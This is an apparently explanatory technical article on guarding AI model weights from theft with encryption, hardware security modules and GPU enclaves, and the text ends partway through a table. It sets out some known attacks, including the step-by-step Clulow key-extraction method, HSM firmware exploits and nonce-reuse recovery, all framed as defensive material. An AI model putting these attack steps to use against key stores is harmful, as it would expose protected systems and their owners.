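# Hardware Security Modules and GPU Enclaves for Protecting AI Model Weights

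## Where model weights lie exposed, and what encryption alone protects

Hardware security modules and GPU enclaves help stop thieves from copying the weights of AI models. A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that creates, stores and uses cryptographic keys without revealing them to the computers it serves. An enclave is a hardware-isolated area of a computer that shields code and data from the machine's operator, and a GPU enclave extends that area to the graphics processors (GPUs) that run AI models. Attestation, which links the two, is a signed report of the software an enclave is running. The signing key is rooted in the chip, and a remote party can check the report before handing over a secret. Both HSMs and enclaves build on ordinary encryption, which stops some thefts by itself.

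Weights are the numbers that a neural network learns in training. They are enough to run the model when combined with a much smaller amount of code describing its architecture. RAND (2024), the US research organisation, focused on weights in a study of AI security because they are the product of everything expensive about a model: the computing power, the training data and the algorithmic improvements. The study cited reported training costs of 78 million dollars for GPT-4 and nearly 200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and frontier models have since become more expensive to train. Running a stolen copy cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

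The financial loss is arguably less serious than the loss of control over the model. Sella Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND study, said in *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that a developer's other defences mostly stop working once someone else has the weights. Nobody monitors the thief's requests, and a little further training removes the refusals that the developer trained into the model. The developer also can't take the copy back. RAND counted at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time, citing reports on a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

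Who would try? An outside hacker starts with no access and has to find a way in. A cloud administrator, where the developer rents its machines, already controls them and may be able to read a server's disks or memory without breaking into anything. An employee may have permission to read the weights outright. Nevo's arithmetic on employees is sobering: if 50 people can read the weights, and each is 98% certain not to leak them, the chance that none of them does is 0.98 to the fiftieth power, or about 36%. (This treats the 50 as independent, which is generous or harsh depending on how the attacker recruits.)

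States can combine all of these routes, and can also bribe or coerce insiders and stockpile unreported software flaws. In announcing the study, RAND said its experts gave an amateur less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting a flaw in a model's machine-learning software, and the most capable states more than 80%. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that its security would not hold against sophisticated insiders or government hackers using advanced techniques, and maintained that no leading developer had reached the level required, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026).

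### The path of one copy

Suppose a developer has finished training a model and wants to serve it from a rented data centre. The training machines write the weights to storage as a set of files. Copies may also be on researchers' laptops. Thiergart (2025), co-lead of an industry task force on defending AI labs against states, mentioned this in the talk *Security* but expected labs to scale it back.

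Security engineers distinguish three states of data, and model weights pass through all of them. Data at rest is stored on a disk, a tape or a backup. Data in transit is moving between machines. Data in use is in memory, where a processor can work on it. Data centres routinely encrypt data at rest and in transit. Encrypting data in use is harder, because a processor needs the unencrypted numbers to compute with them.

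The weights are encrypted on disk. When a GPU server requests them, the storage service typically checks the server's credentials, decrypts the file in its own memory, and encrypts it again for transit with TLS, the protocol that also secures web traffic. The GPU server removes the TLS encryption on arrival, which leaves the weights in its main memory as plaintext. The server then copies them over its internal bus to the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) inside each GPU package. They stay there unencrypted for as long as the model runs, because the GPU reads them again for each new token or batch of tokens.

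A developer can improve on this by encrypting the file itself before uploading it. The storage service then never sees plaintext. Further down the path the extra layer makes no difference:

| Where the copy is | State | With storage and link encryption only | With the file encrypted by its owner too |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disk or backup | At rest | Ciphertext | Ciphertext |
| Storage server's memory | In use | Plaintext, briefly | Ciphertext |
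| Network | In transit | Ciphertext | Ciphertext |
| GPU server's main memory | In use | Plaintext | Plaintext after decryption |
| Bus to the GPU | In transit, inside the machine | Plaintext | Plaintext |
| GPU memory | In use | Plaintext | Plaintext |

### How AES-GCM encrypts the file

AES-GCM is the usual way to encrypt such a file. AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, is a cipher that scrambles 16 bytes at a time under a secret key. GCM, or Galois/Counter Mode, applies AES to long messages. Dworkin's *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation* (2007) specified GCM for NIST, the US standards institute. NIST is preparing a revision, but its *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) included no draft text, so the 2007 version is still current.

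AES-GCM is *authenticated* encryption, which hides the data and also reveals any tampering with it. The CryptoSys software manual page *AES-GCM authenticated encryption* lists four inputs: the secret key, a nonce (a number used only once), the plaintext, and optional "associated data" that stays readable but is also checked for tampering. The outputs are a ciphertext exactly as long as the plaintext and an authentication tag, normally 16 bytes.

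Inside, the method runs as follows. Call the key $K$ and the 12-byte nonce $N$.

1. Split the plaintext into 16-byte blocks $P_1, P_2, \ldots$
2. For each block, append a 4-byte counter to the nonce and encrypt the result with AES. This yields 16 bytes that look random to anyone without the key.
3. Combine those bytes with the plaintext block by exclusive-or (XOR, a bit-by-bit comparison that undoes itself when repeated): $C_i = P_i \oplus E_K(N \,\|\, i+1)$.
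4. Compute the tag. The associated data, the ciphertext blocks and their lengths serve as the coefficients of a polynomial, which the method evaluates at a secret point derived from $K$. It then masks the answer with $E_K(N \,\|\, 1)$. Step 3 starts its counter at 2, so no block of the file uses the same value.

To decrypt, the reader first recomputes the tag. If even one bit of the ciphertext or associated data has changed, the tags will almost certainly differ, and the reader discards the data. If the tags match, the reader repeats steps 2 and 3, and the XOR turns the ciphertext back into plaintext.

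The counter sets a hard limit on length. Four bytes give $2^{32}$ values, of which the tag takes one and zero goes unused. That leaves $2^{32}-2$ blocks of 16 bytes, or $2^{36}-32$ bytes, a hair under 64 GiB. (The internet standard for AES-GCM gives a figure one byte too high, an error that Smith (2017), in *RFC Errata*, reported.)

A draft from the Internet Research Task Force (IRTF) sets a stricter rule for the nonce, allowing each key and nonce pair to be used only once. As step 3 shows, two files encrypted with the same key and nonce get the same random-looking bytes, so XORing the two ciphertexts cancels those bytes and leaves the XOR of the two plaintexts. This is a practical worry for model weights because one file may be an openly published base model and the other a private version of it. Anyone with both ciphertexts could then XOR that result with the public model to recover the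 private one in full.

### A worked example

Take a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each. The file is $10^{12}$ bytes, or 1 TB. Divide by the limit:

$$\frac{10^{12}}{2^{36}-32} \approx 14.55$$

One AES-GCM call cannot encrypt the whole file, so the owner has to split it into at least 15 pieces, 14 of the maximum size and a remainder of about 38 GB, each with its own nonce and tag. Each piece's number can serve as its nonce, provided the key never encrypts anything else. The owner should also include the model's name, its version and the piece's position in the associated data. Otherwise, someone with write access to the storage could reorder pieces of equal length, or substitute a piece from another version encrypted under the same key, and every tag would still verify.

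Each piece needs 12 extra bytes for a nonce and 16 for a tag, which adds only 420 bytes in all. In practice engineers would choose far smaller pieces, because software should not use any part of a piece before verifying its tag, and holding 64 GiB of unverified data in memory is awkward. Splitting the file into 1 MiB pieces would produce about 954,000 of them and add about 27 MB, still under 0.003% of the file's size.

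The key, meanwhile, is 32 bytes long. Whoever has those 32 bytes and a copy of the ciphertext has the model.

### Envelope encryption

The 32-byte key must therefore be guarded, which is much easier than guarding a terabyte of weights. Envelope encryption takes advantage of this by using two keys. The *data key* encrypts the weights, and the *wrapping key*, which stays inside an HSM, encrypts the data key.

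To store the model:

1. The owner's machine generates a random 32-byte data key and encrypts the weights with it, piece by piece.
2. It sends the data key to the HSM, which encrypts it under the wrapping key and returns the result, the wrapped key.
3. The machine stores the wrapped key next to the encrypted weights and erases its plaintext copy of the data key.

To load the model:

4. The GPU server fetches the encrypted weights and the wrapped key, and sends the wrapped key to the HSM along with proof of its own identity.
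5. The HSM checks whether that server has permission, unwraps the data key and sends it back over a protected link.
6. The server decrypts the pieces and checks their tags.

Cloud providers sell a refined version of this as a service. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, says its key service combines the wrapping key with a fresh random value to derive a new 256-bit key for each call, then runs AES-GCM with that derived key and a random 96-bit nonce. The customer gets back a package containing the random value, the nonce, the ciphertext and the tag. Because the derived key changes every time, two calls that happened to draw the same nonce would not cause the reuse problem described above.

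With this arrangement, the HSM, which is slow by data-centre standards, processes only a 32-byte data key instead of a terabyte of weights. The owner can replace the wrapping key by rewrapping the data key, without re-encrypting the weights. The owner can also cut off a server by configuring the HSM to refuse its requests, without tracking down every copy of the file. However, rewrapping does not help if the data key has already leaked. The owner then has to re-encrypt the full terabyte under a new key, and a thief with the leaked key can still decrypt any old ciphertext they hold.

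### What this stops

A thief who pulls a disk from a rack gets ciphertext and a wrapped key. Both are useless without the HSM, since trying all $2^{256}$ possible data keys is infeasible. A copied backup is just as useless, unless it includes a configuration file in which someone left the plaintext data key.

Someone who taps the network also records only ciphertext, but there the protection depends on more than AES. Before a TLS connection can encrypt anything, the two ends must agree on a key, which they do with public-key methods, often ones based on elliptic curves. In December 2026, OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement with Anthropic that researchers at the two companies, testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not publish which. Security experts cited in Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate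 Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* mentioned 256-bit elliptic-curve methods as an example of the older technology now at greater risk. US officials saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the National Security Agency (NSA) warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted traffic to read later, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

A recorded transfer of model weights would be a good candidate for that treatment. If TLS was the only layer, breaking its key agreement exposes the model. If the owner had also encrypted the file with a data key, an eavesdropper who breaks TLS still faces AES-GCM, which involves no public-key mathematics. *How to Respond Not if but When* (Knodel, 2026) explains that the post-quantum standards governments are now urging replace RSA and elliptic-curve methods. They do not replace AES. However, in step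 5 above, the data key also travels over a link from the HSM to the server. If that link relied on the same weak key agreement, an eavesdropper who recorded both transfers gets the key and the file. OpenAI and Anthropic say they will finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027.

### Where it ends

The protection ends at step 6. Once the server has the data key, it holds the key and the decrypted weights in main memory, and soon afterwards it loads the weights into GPU memory too. An administrator who controls the host (the physical server and the software that runs it), or malware with the same privileges, can copy that memory.

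Getting malware onto such a machine is hard, but states have carried out similar attacks. Nevo's example was the attack on SolarWinds, a maker of network software, which investigators attribute to Russian foreign intelligence. The attackers corrupted the company's update mechanism, and some 18,000 organisations installed a backdoor along with their updates. The attackers then singled out more than 200 of them, including Microsoft and the Pentagon, and went unnoticed for about 14 months. Disk encryption does little to stop such an intruder, who reads the data after the victim's machine has decrypted it.

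An intruder may not need access to the memory, because the HSM in step 5 releases the data key to any machine that presents the right credentials, and stealing those may be enough. The key is also far easier to get out unnoticed than the model. RAND took some comfort from the size of frontier weights, which makes copying them easier to notice. At a gigabit per second, 1 TB takes over two hours to transfer, whereas the data key is only 64 characters when typed out. An attacker who obtained an encrypted backup earlier, when it seemed harmless, needs only that key to decrypt it.

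The person or system that holds the key must decrypt the weights before the model can run. An HSM limits who can obtain the key, but it can't control what the recipient does afterward.

### Computing without decrypting

Cryptographers have tried to solve this problem with homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers and get an encrypted answer without holding the key. A server could in principle run a whole model this way, but each multiplication uses up part of a ciphertext's capacity for further computation, and restoring that capacity takes a computationally intensive operation called bootstrapping. A language model needs a great many multiplications in sequence, so it would have to repeat this operation many times.

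Computing on encrypted data has become much faster. In *TurboFHE*, You, Yang and colleagues (2026) cut the time for one encrypted pass through BERT-Base, a small language model from 2018, to 24.6 seconds on a single A100 GPU. An earlier system had reported 602 seconds. For Llama-3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, they needed 94.5 seconds on one H100 GPU, or 25.3 seconds on eight, just to process a prompt of 128 encrypted tokens. For generating output, Yu, Soto and colleagues (2026) report in *Cachemir* just under 100 seconds per token on a GPU, whereas an unencrypted model of that size produces many tokens a second.

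These systems hide the customer's prompt from the server, but the server holds the weights in plaintext throughout. The threat model in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026) explicitly excludes the server's weights from protection. To hide the weights from the machine's operator, the owner would have to encrypt them as well, and the server would then multiply ciphertext by ciphertext in every layer where it now multiplies ciphertext by plain numbers. That operation requires substantially more computation, according to *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026). The answers would also be encrypted under the owner's key, so the owner would have to be available to decrypt each one.

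The trillion-parameter model in the example above is 125 times the size of Llama-3-8B. If *Cachemir*'s time per token for Llama-3-8B grew in proportion to model size, the larger model would take about three and a half hours per token, even with its weights unencrypted.

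## How hardware security modules guard encryption keys

Until computing on encrypted weights becomes practical, a server needs the data key to run the model, so the owner's best control is to choose which servers get it. The HSM enforces that choice because only it can unwrap the key.

According to AWS, an HSM both stores keys and performs cryptographic operations with them. It therefore doesn't have to release a key each time the key is used. Some HSMs are chips or cards inside a server, and others are boxes in a data-centre rack that many servers reach over the network.

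### Inside the enclosure

Someone who steals a hardware security module should not be able to extract its keys. In the stronger designs, a mesh of fine conductive tracks surrounds the processor and memory, and hard resin fills the gaps. Drilling through the mesh breaks a track, and a battery-powered circuit then erases the keys. Sensors trigger the same erasure at unusual temperatures and voltages, because chilled memory chips keep their contents for longer after losing power, and a voltage glitch can make a processor skip a security check. Because the erasure has to be fast, many designs encrypt every stored key under one internal master key and erase only the master key.

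Keys come from a random number generator. A physical source such as electrical noise supplies unpredictable bits, and an algorithm expands them into as many as the device needs. If an attacker can guess those bits, the enclosure doesn't protect the keys. In 2019 Yubico disclosed such a fault in the government-certified version of its YubiKey, a USB security token. The self-tests required for certification had left predictable data in the buffer that supplied the first random values after power-up. 808bits' *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026) points out that this made the certified token weaker than the consumer model.

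Servers communicate with the HSM through a fixed list of commands, such as generate, encrypt, decrypt and sign. The most common standard for these commands is PKCS #11. It has no command for reading arbitrary memory, and it gives each key attributes that limit what the commands can do with it. The owner can permanently mark a key as sensitive, which stops any command from returning it in plaintext, and as non-extractable, which stops users from exporting it even in encrypted form.

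Other attributes list the operations that each key may perform, and some combinations are dangerous. Jolyon Clulow, a cryptographer, showed in 2003 what an attacker with an ordinary login can do with a key $K$ that is allowed both to wrap other keys and to decrypt data:

1. Ask the HSM to wrap a secret key $T$ under $K$. The HSM returns a ciphertext.
2. Submit that ciphertext as though it were ordinary data, and ask the HSM to decrypt it with $K$.
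3. The HSM returns $T$ in plaintext.

Both commands are legitimate when used separately. The remedy is to never give one key both permissions, and to mark $T$ as non-extractable if it does not need to leave the module.

### Officers, quorums and backups

An HSM keeps its own list of users, separate from the accounts on the servers around it. According to *AWS CloudHSM*, from the training site Tutorials Dojo, crypto officers in AWS's cloud HSM service create and delete users but can't use keys, while crypto users can use keys but can't manage accounts. A GPU server would log in as a crypto user.

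The separation has a gap, because an officer can reset a crypto user's password and log in as that user. Quorum approval closes the gap by requiring several officers to agree before the HSM carries out a sensitive command. In one version, the HSM issues a one-time token for the command, the officers sign it with their own keys, and the HSM counts the valid signatures.

Other manufacturers split a secret across smart cards, using a method that Adi Shamir published in 1979. To require any three of five cards, the device picks a random parabola

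$$f(x) = s + a_1x + a_2x^2$$

where $s$ is the secret, and stores one point of the curve on each card. (The arithmetic is done in a finite field, so that the points leak nothing.) Three points determine the parabola, and with it $s$. Two points are consistent with every possible value of $s$, so two cards are worth no more than none.

How much does this help against insiders? Take the 2% chance of betrayal per person from Nevo's example, and five officers. If any one of them can act alone, the chance that at least one is disloyal is $1 - 0.98^5$, or 9.6%. If three must cooperate, it is

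$$\sum_{i=3}^{5}\binom{5}{i}\,0.02^{i}\,0.98^{5-i} \approx 0.008\%$$

or about 1 in 13,000. This again assumes that the officers are independent, and a state that recruits or threatens several at once would break the assumption. The quorum also makes the system harder to operate. If each officer is unreachable 10% of the time, three or more are unreachable nearly 1% of the time, and the HSM then can't carry out the command at all.

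Quorums mostly protect administrative tasks such as creating users, restoring backups and changing policies. A serving fleet restarts machines at all hours, and few owners would want three people to approve each restart. Routine requests for the data key therefore usually need only a single login, and the audit log is the main check on them. The log records which user requested which operation and when, but not what the server did with the key afterwards, because that happens outside the HSM.

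If an HSM fails, the keys stored on it are lost, so owners run several. An AWS cluster can have up to 28 HSMs, which synchronise automatically and share the load. Adding units raises capacity, though less than proportionally. According to AWS, going from two HSMs to six increases the rate of 2,048-bit RSA signatures from 2,000 a second to 5,000. For backups, the HSM encrypts its contents so that only another HSM of a compatible type can restore them. Backups allow a non-extractable key to survive a fire, but they also mean the owner has to guard the right to restore them as carefully as the original device.

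### One unwrap request

Suppose a GPU server restarts and must reload the trillion-parameter model. It has fetched the encrypted weights and the wrapped key from storage.

1. The server opens an encrypted connection to the HSM. With mutual TLS, which AWS (2024) supports on its newer HSM type, each end has to prove its identity with a certificate.
2. The server logs in as a crypto user, with a password or other credential that it must itself have stored somewhere.
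3. It sends the wrapped key, the nonce, the tag and the associated data (the model's name and version, say), and identifies the wrapping key it wants the HSM to use.
4. The HSM checks that this user may use that wrapping key, and that the key's attributes allow decryption.
5. It recomputes the tag. If anyone has altered the wrapped key, or the server has named the wrong model, the tags differ and the HSM returns an error.
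6. It decrypts the data key, sends the 32 bytes back over the encrypted connection, and adds an entry to its log.

PKCS #11 also has a safer command, "unwrap", which leaves the unwrapped key inside the HSM and returns only a handle, a reference number that the server can use in later commands. This works well when the HSM does all the later cryptography. A GPU server has to decrypt a terabyte quickly on its own processors, so it needs the key itself and gets it with the ordinary decrypt command.

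After step 6, the HSM can no longer protect the data key. Steps 1 to 5 check only credentials, so stolen credentials would also work unless the owner requires attestation as well.

### Why the weights stay outside

It would be safer, in one respect, to send the weights through the HSM and never release the data key, which is so much easier to steal. Published limits for Azure Cloud HSM, a service in which each customer gets its own HSMs, show why owners don't do this. Microsoft's *Service limits* gives 10,000 AES-GCM decryptions a second, each of a 4 KB packet, with one of the service's three partitions available. That is 40.96 MB a second, so the time for 1 TB is

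$$\frac{10^{12}}{10{,}000 \times 4{,}096} \approx 24{,}400 \text{ seconds}$$

or about 6.8 hours. With all three partitions running, throughput may be up to three times higher, which brings the time down to 2.3 hours. And this is for one server. If a thousand servers each needed the model, the HSMs would be busy for about three months even at the higher rate.

The same service can unwrap 10,000 AES keys a second on one partition, so it could unwrap one key for each of a thousand servers in a tenth of a second. In practice, the network and the software in front of the HSM slow this down. Thales, which makes HSMs, tested one behind its own key-management server with ten simulated users. Its *AWS XKS Performance Summary* reports about 550 requests a second, with 90% answered within 23 milliseconds. At that rate, a thousand servers would all have their keys in under two seconds.

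The type of key can greatly affect how fast an HSM unwraps it, however. In *Unexpectedly low performance of unwrapping RSA keys on CloudHSM*, a post on AWS's user forum, a customer measured about 2.5 unwraps a second per HSM for RSA private keys, and about 1.2 on a cluster in its government-approved mode. Weights are encrypted with AES keys, so these figures don't apply directly, but they are a good reason to test a restart of the whole fleet before relying on one.

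HSMs also have too little storage for model weights. Azure Cloud HSM holds at most 3,200 AES keys, which at 32 bytes each come to about 100 kilobytes, whereas RAND already put the size of frontier models' weights in the terabytes in 2024. RAND suggested that developers could still treat weights somewhat as an HSM treats keys. Most people and programs that use a model never need to read all its weights, so the developer can put them behind an interface that returns answers but doesn't allow the weights to be copied. But the hardware behind that interface has to run the model, and an HSM is far too small for that.

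### What certification covers

Buyers can't easily test an HSM's defences themselves, so most rely on certificates under FIPS 140-3, the US government standard for cryptographic modules. NIST runs the scheme together with Canada's cybersecurity agency, and independent laboratories do the testing. The standard mostly points to an international one, ISO/IEC 19790, for its requirements, and it has four levels. Level 1 demands little physical protection. The others add the following:

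| Level | Physical protection | How operators log in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | Seals or coatings that show visible signs of tampering | By role, such as officer or user |
| 3 | A strong enclosure that erases unprotected keys when someone opens a cover | As identified individuals |
| 4 | A complete envelope that detects penetration from any direction and erases the keys; active protection against abnormal voltage and temperature | As identified individuals, with more than one factor |

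The difference between Levels 2 and 3 is important for weights in a rented data centre. A Level 2 device may show that someone opened it, but only when someone inspects it, and by then the key may be gone. UDinfo's encrypted solid-state drives, for example, received a Level 2 certificate in August 2026. According to Mittelstand Cafe's *Industrielle SSDs mit FIPS 140-3*, they show visible traces of tampering and use role-based access control. AWS's newer cloud HSMs are certified at Level 3. The current standard adds testing against non-invasive attacks at the higher levels, according to the consultancy Encryption Consulting. Such attacks infer a key from a device's power use or radio emissions without opening it.

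Many HSMs in service still have certificates under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort* set 21 September 2026 as the date for moving all of these certificates from active status to a "historical" list (covered that day in Ivezic, 2026, *FIPS 140-2 Sunset*). NIST still supports buying and using the devices for existing systems, but US agencies should no longer include them in new procurements, 808bits notes, which in practice pushes suppliers towards FIPS 140-3.

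A certificate applies to one firmware version in one configuration. An owner who installs a security fix may therefore be running uncertified firmware until the new version passes, which can take a long time. Hurst (2026), in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*, found that OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, shipped post-quantum algorithms in April 2025 and received its certificate for them 19 months later. Hurst also found that only 23 of 854 FIPS 140-3 records in December 2026 covered either of the two main post-quantum algorithms, and only six of those 23 were for HSMs. An owner who needs certified equipment therefore has few ways to protect the link that carries the data key from someone who records the traffic now to decrypt later.

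Certificates can also become outdated as new vulnerabilities emerge, as Mariia Bakhtina, a researcher at Masaryk University, discussed in Help Net Security's *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it* (2026). Her team matched known vulnerabilities to certified products, excluding smartcards, and found that about six in ten of the vulnerabilities became known after certification. Most of the team's data is on Common Criteria, a separate international scheme. Some customers also don't use the configuration they paid for. A sales engineer at a large HSM vendor told 808bits that over 90% of customers who buy FIPS-enabled HSMs switch FIPS mode off. This is one unnamed person's estimate, but any owner can check the setting on their own HSM.

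### Who controls the wrapping key

The same model of HSM can give its owner very different degrees of control, depending on who runs it.

| Arrangement | Who has the hardware | Who decides which requests succeed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Owner's own HSM | The owner | The owner's officers |
| Dedicated cloud HSM | The cloud provider | The customer's officers |
| Cloud key service | The cloud provider | The provider's access system, following the customer's policy |
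| Software key store | Whoever runs the server | Whoever runs the server |

A developer that owns its HSMs fully controls them, but must also provide staff to run them, update them and replace them when they fail. With a dedicated cloud HSM, the provider maintains the hardware. AWS says it monitors the health and network availability of these HSMs while the customer controls the keys. The customer still relies on the provider for sound hardware and firmware, and for physical security.

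A cloud key service is easier to use. The provider runs a shared fleet of HSMs, and the customer writes a policy saying which accounts may use which key. The wrapping key is still in hardware, but the provider's access system decides which requests the HSM carries out. An attacker who takes over the customer's administrator account can rewrite the policy and request the data key as an authorised user. Some customers keep the wrapping key outside the cloud and have the provider's service forward each request to them, the setup that Thales was testing. They can then refuse requests without the provider's cooperation.

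A software key store keeps the wrapping key in a server's ordinary memory and relies on the operating system to protect it. Such software can also be certified. For example, NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016) lists the Go programming language's cryptographic library as a Level 1 module, with physical security marked "N/A". Anyone with full control of the server can still copy the wrapping key and use it to unwrap every data key it has protected, even if the certified cryptography is flawless.

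### The stolen Microsoft key

In May and June 2023, hackers whom Microsoft calls Storm-0558, and whom investigators associate with the Chinese government, read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. They downloaded about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. They had a copy of a key that Microsoft used to sign access tokens, the digital passes that let a user into an account, so they could make their own tokens and get in without anyone's password.

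The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) found that Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts only. A flaw in how its email service checked tokens let the key open business and government accounts too. Microsoft replaced consumer signing keys by hand and had meant to retire this one in March 2021, but it stopped replacing them that year after a large outage linked to the process. Nobody received an alert that the key was still valid.

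The Board never learned how the hackers got the key, because Microsoft didn't know. The company investigated 46 hypotheses and in September 2023 published the one it then thought most probable. Under that hypothesis, a signing system crashed in 2021, the key ended up in a file recording the contents of the system's memory, and engineers moved the file to a network where the hackers controlled an employee's account. Microsoft later told the Board that it had found no such file containing the key. Even so, a key in ordinary memory can end up in files that nobody thinks of as secret.

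The Board judged that Microsoft had "insufficiently protected" the key. It recommended isolated key storage, using dedicated HSMs where feasible, and listed this among measures that would have helped prevent, limit or detect the intrusion. This clearly implies that the key was outside an HSM. The Board also accepted that traditional HSMs may not be viable for some services at very large scale. It said cloud providers should log all access to such keys and keep the logs for at least two years after a key expires.

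In September 2024, Microsoft announced that it had since moved these signing keys into HSMs. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) reports that the company has also moved the consumer signing service into confidential virtual machines, which are enclaves that each contain a whole virtual machine. Protecting the service makes sense because an intruder who controls it can have the HSM sign false tokens without seeing the key. That intruder can sign tokens only while in control of the service, whereas Storm-0558 could use its copy of the key from anywhere.

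An HSM protects a signing key better than it protects a model. A signing service needs only signatures, so the key never has to leave the HSM, but a GPU server needs the data key itself. Microsoft, which develops and hosts AI models, reports that its use of HSMs includes automatically replacing sign-in keys and installing HSM chips of its own design in Azure's infrastructure. The sign-in measures would make it harder to impersonate someone with access to weights.

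### Flaws, outages and lost keys

Bugs in an HSM's software can expose the keys it protects. In 2019 Gabriel Campana and Jean-Baptiste Bédrune, of the security team at the cryptocurrency-wallet maker Ledger, presented an attack on an HSM from a major manufacturer. They used the manufacturer's development kit to access the internals of a test device, then sent malformed input to its PKCS #11 commands until they found memory errors. An attacker could exploit these errors from a connected computer without logging in. The researchers used them to bypass the access controls, and exploited a second flaw, in the firmware signature check, to install their own firmware, which copied out every secret in the device. The manufacturer released fixes, but the key attributes, roles and quorums described above would not have stopped anyone who found the bugs first.

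More recent research has recovered keys from certified chips without any software bug of that kind. In the 2024 EUCLEAK attack, Thomas Roche of the French firm NinjaLab measured the radio emissions of Infineon security chips and worked out their elliptic-curve signing keys. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and affected products including YubiKeys and Yubico's small HSM. An attacker needs physical possession of the device and expensive equipment. The flaw concerns signatures, so it wouldn't directly expose an AES wrapping key.

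An HSM is also a single point of failure for loading models. If it goes down, models already in GPU memory keep running, but a server that restarts can't decrypt its weights. A slow HSM can be nearly as bad. Customers of AWS's newer HSM type found that logins became much slower when many clients connected at once, as happens when a fleet restarts. According to HashiCorp's *Increased Authentication Latency with AWS CloudHSM hsm2m.medium Instance Type*, AWS fixed the firmware in December 2025, though customers with older clusters had to reset their users' passwords to benefit. Operators can protect against outages by letting servers keep the data key on disk, but then anyone who steals the disk can again decrypt the model.

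Losing the wrapping key for good is worse, because without it even the owner can't decrypt the data key, and so can't decrypt the weights. Owners sometimes destroy the key on purpose when they retire a model, since this makes every encrypted copy useless, including forgotten backups. Replicas and backups guard against a broken device, but they don't help if someone deletes the key from the whole cluster and no backup remains, or if three of the five cards needed to restore the backup are missing. The developer would then have to find an unencrypted copy of the weights, which it was trying to avoid keeping, or train the model again.

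## How a GPU enclave shields weights from the machine's operator

Once the HSM has released the data key, the weights are in plaintext in the server's main memory, on the bus to the GPU and in GPU memory. Whoever operates the server can normally read all three. A GPU enclave prevents this with two pieces of hardware, usually from different manufacturers. The CPU, from Intel or AMD, runs the owner's software in a confidential virtual machine. The GPU runs in confidential mode, which NVIDIA introduced with its Hopper generation (the H100 and H200).

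### The confidential virtual machine

A cloud provider typically divides each physical server into virtual machines, which behave like separate computers. A program called the hypervisor creates them, assigns them memory and decides when each one runs. An ordinary hypervisor can also read all of that memory, and providers use this ability to take snapshots or to move a running virtual machine to another server. An administrator who controls the hypervisor can therefore copy the weights without logging in to the customer's virtual machine.

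A confidential virtual machine encrypts its memory with a key that the hypervisor never gets. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) explain the mechanism in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study from IBM Research and Ohio State University. Each confidential virtual machine has its own temporary key. An AES engine in the memory controller, the part of the processor that communicates with the memory chips, encrypts data as it leaves the processor and decrypts it when it returns. The weights are in plaintext only inside the processor, so an administrator who copies the server's memory gets ciphertext.

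Encryption alone wouldn't stop a malicious hypervisor from overwriting a page of memory or restoring an old copy of it. Intel's TDX (Trust Domain Extensions) and AMD's SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging) deal with this differently. SEV-SNP keeps a table of which virtual machine owns each page, and the processor checks the table before allowing a write. TDX places a small program signed by Intel between the hypervisor and the virtual machine, and the hypervisor must go through it to add or remove a private page. If the hypervisor writes to the page directly, the processor raises an error the next time the virtual machine reads it. AMD's earlier versions lacked this kind of protection, which is why NVIDIA's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) recommends SEV-SNP.

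This memory encryption is simpler than the AES-GCM used for files. It doesn't use a fresh nonce for each write, so the same data written to the same address produces the same ciphertext, which some physical attacks exploit.

The hypervisor still allocates memory and processor time, so it can withhold them from the virtual machine or shut it down. Neither the CPU makers nor NVIDIA tries to prevent this. That seems a reasonable tradeoff for protecting model weights, since an operator who shuts down the virtual machine interrupts the service but doesn't get the model.

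The bigger limitation is that the enclave trusts everything inside the virtual machine, including its operating system, the GPU driver and the software that serves the model. A hacker who breaks into that software over the network is inside the enclave. Gu and colleagues point out that compromising the virtual machine also undermines the GPU's protection, because the virtual machine holds the sensitive data before it reaches the GPU and has full rights to configure the GPU.

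Whom the enclave protects against depends on the kind of deployment, and NVIDIA's documentation describes three. In one, meant for AI labs with dedicated servers, the lab runs the host software itself. The company that owns the building and the machines is outside the trust boundary, but the lab's own administrators are inside it, so the lab needs another way to protect its weights from its staff. In the other two, the customer controls only a virtual machine or a container (a packaged application), and the enclave shields it from the host's software and administrators.

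### Why the GPU needs its own protection

Network cards and disks normally use direct memory access (DMA), which lets them read and write a server's memory without involving the CPU. A confidential virtual machine blocks them from its private memory because the host controls them. Instead, the virtual machine encrypts the data and puts the ciphertext in a shared area of memory, where the device can read it. This works well for a disk, which only has to store the bytes.

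A GPU needs the plaintext weights to compute with them, and the weights reach it over PCIe, the standard connection between a CPU and its devices. The host can observe or interfere with that traffic. According to Gu and colleagues, earlier research had shown that an attacker could reconstruct neural networks by snooping on memory and PCIe buses. The GPU therefore has to prove its identity, decrypt what it receives, and keep the host from accessing the decrypted weights.

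NVIDIA spread these jobs over several small processors inside the H100, separate from the cores that run the model:

| Part of the H100 | Main jobs in confidential mode | Session keys |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Foundation Security Processor (FSP) | Starts first and checks the next firmware to load | None |
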